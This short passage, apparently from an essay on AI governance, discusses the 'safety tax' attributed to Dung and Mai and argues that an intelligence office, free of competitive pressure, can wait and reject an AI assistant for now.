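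Refusing to deploy has drawbacks too, since people lose the benefits and a competitor may go ahead anyway. Dung and Mai call what developers give up to make AI safe a "safety tax" and point out that developers are less likely to accept a higher one. For example, building only systems as weak as those of 2010 would prevent catastrophes, but many developers would refuse to do so.

That objection applies more to companies racing to sell a model than to an intelligence office choosing a tool. No competitor will take over the office's port assessments if it waits. The office can't take back a leaked report, but if it rejects the assistant this year, it can test a better one next year.
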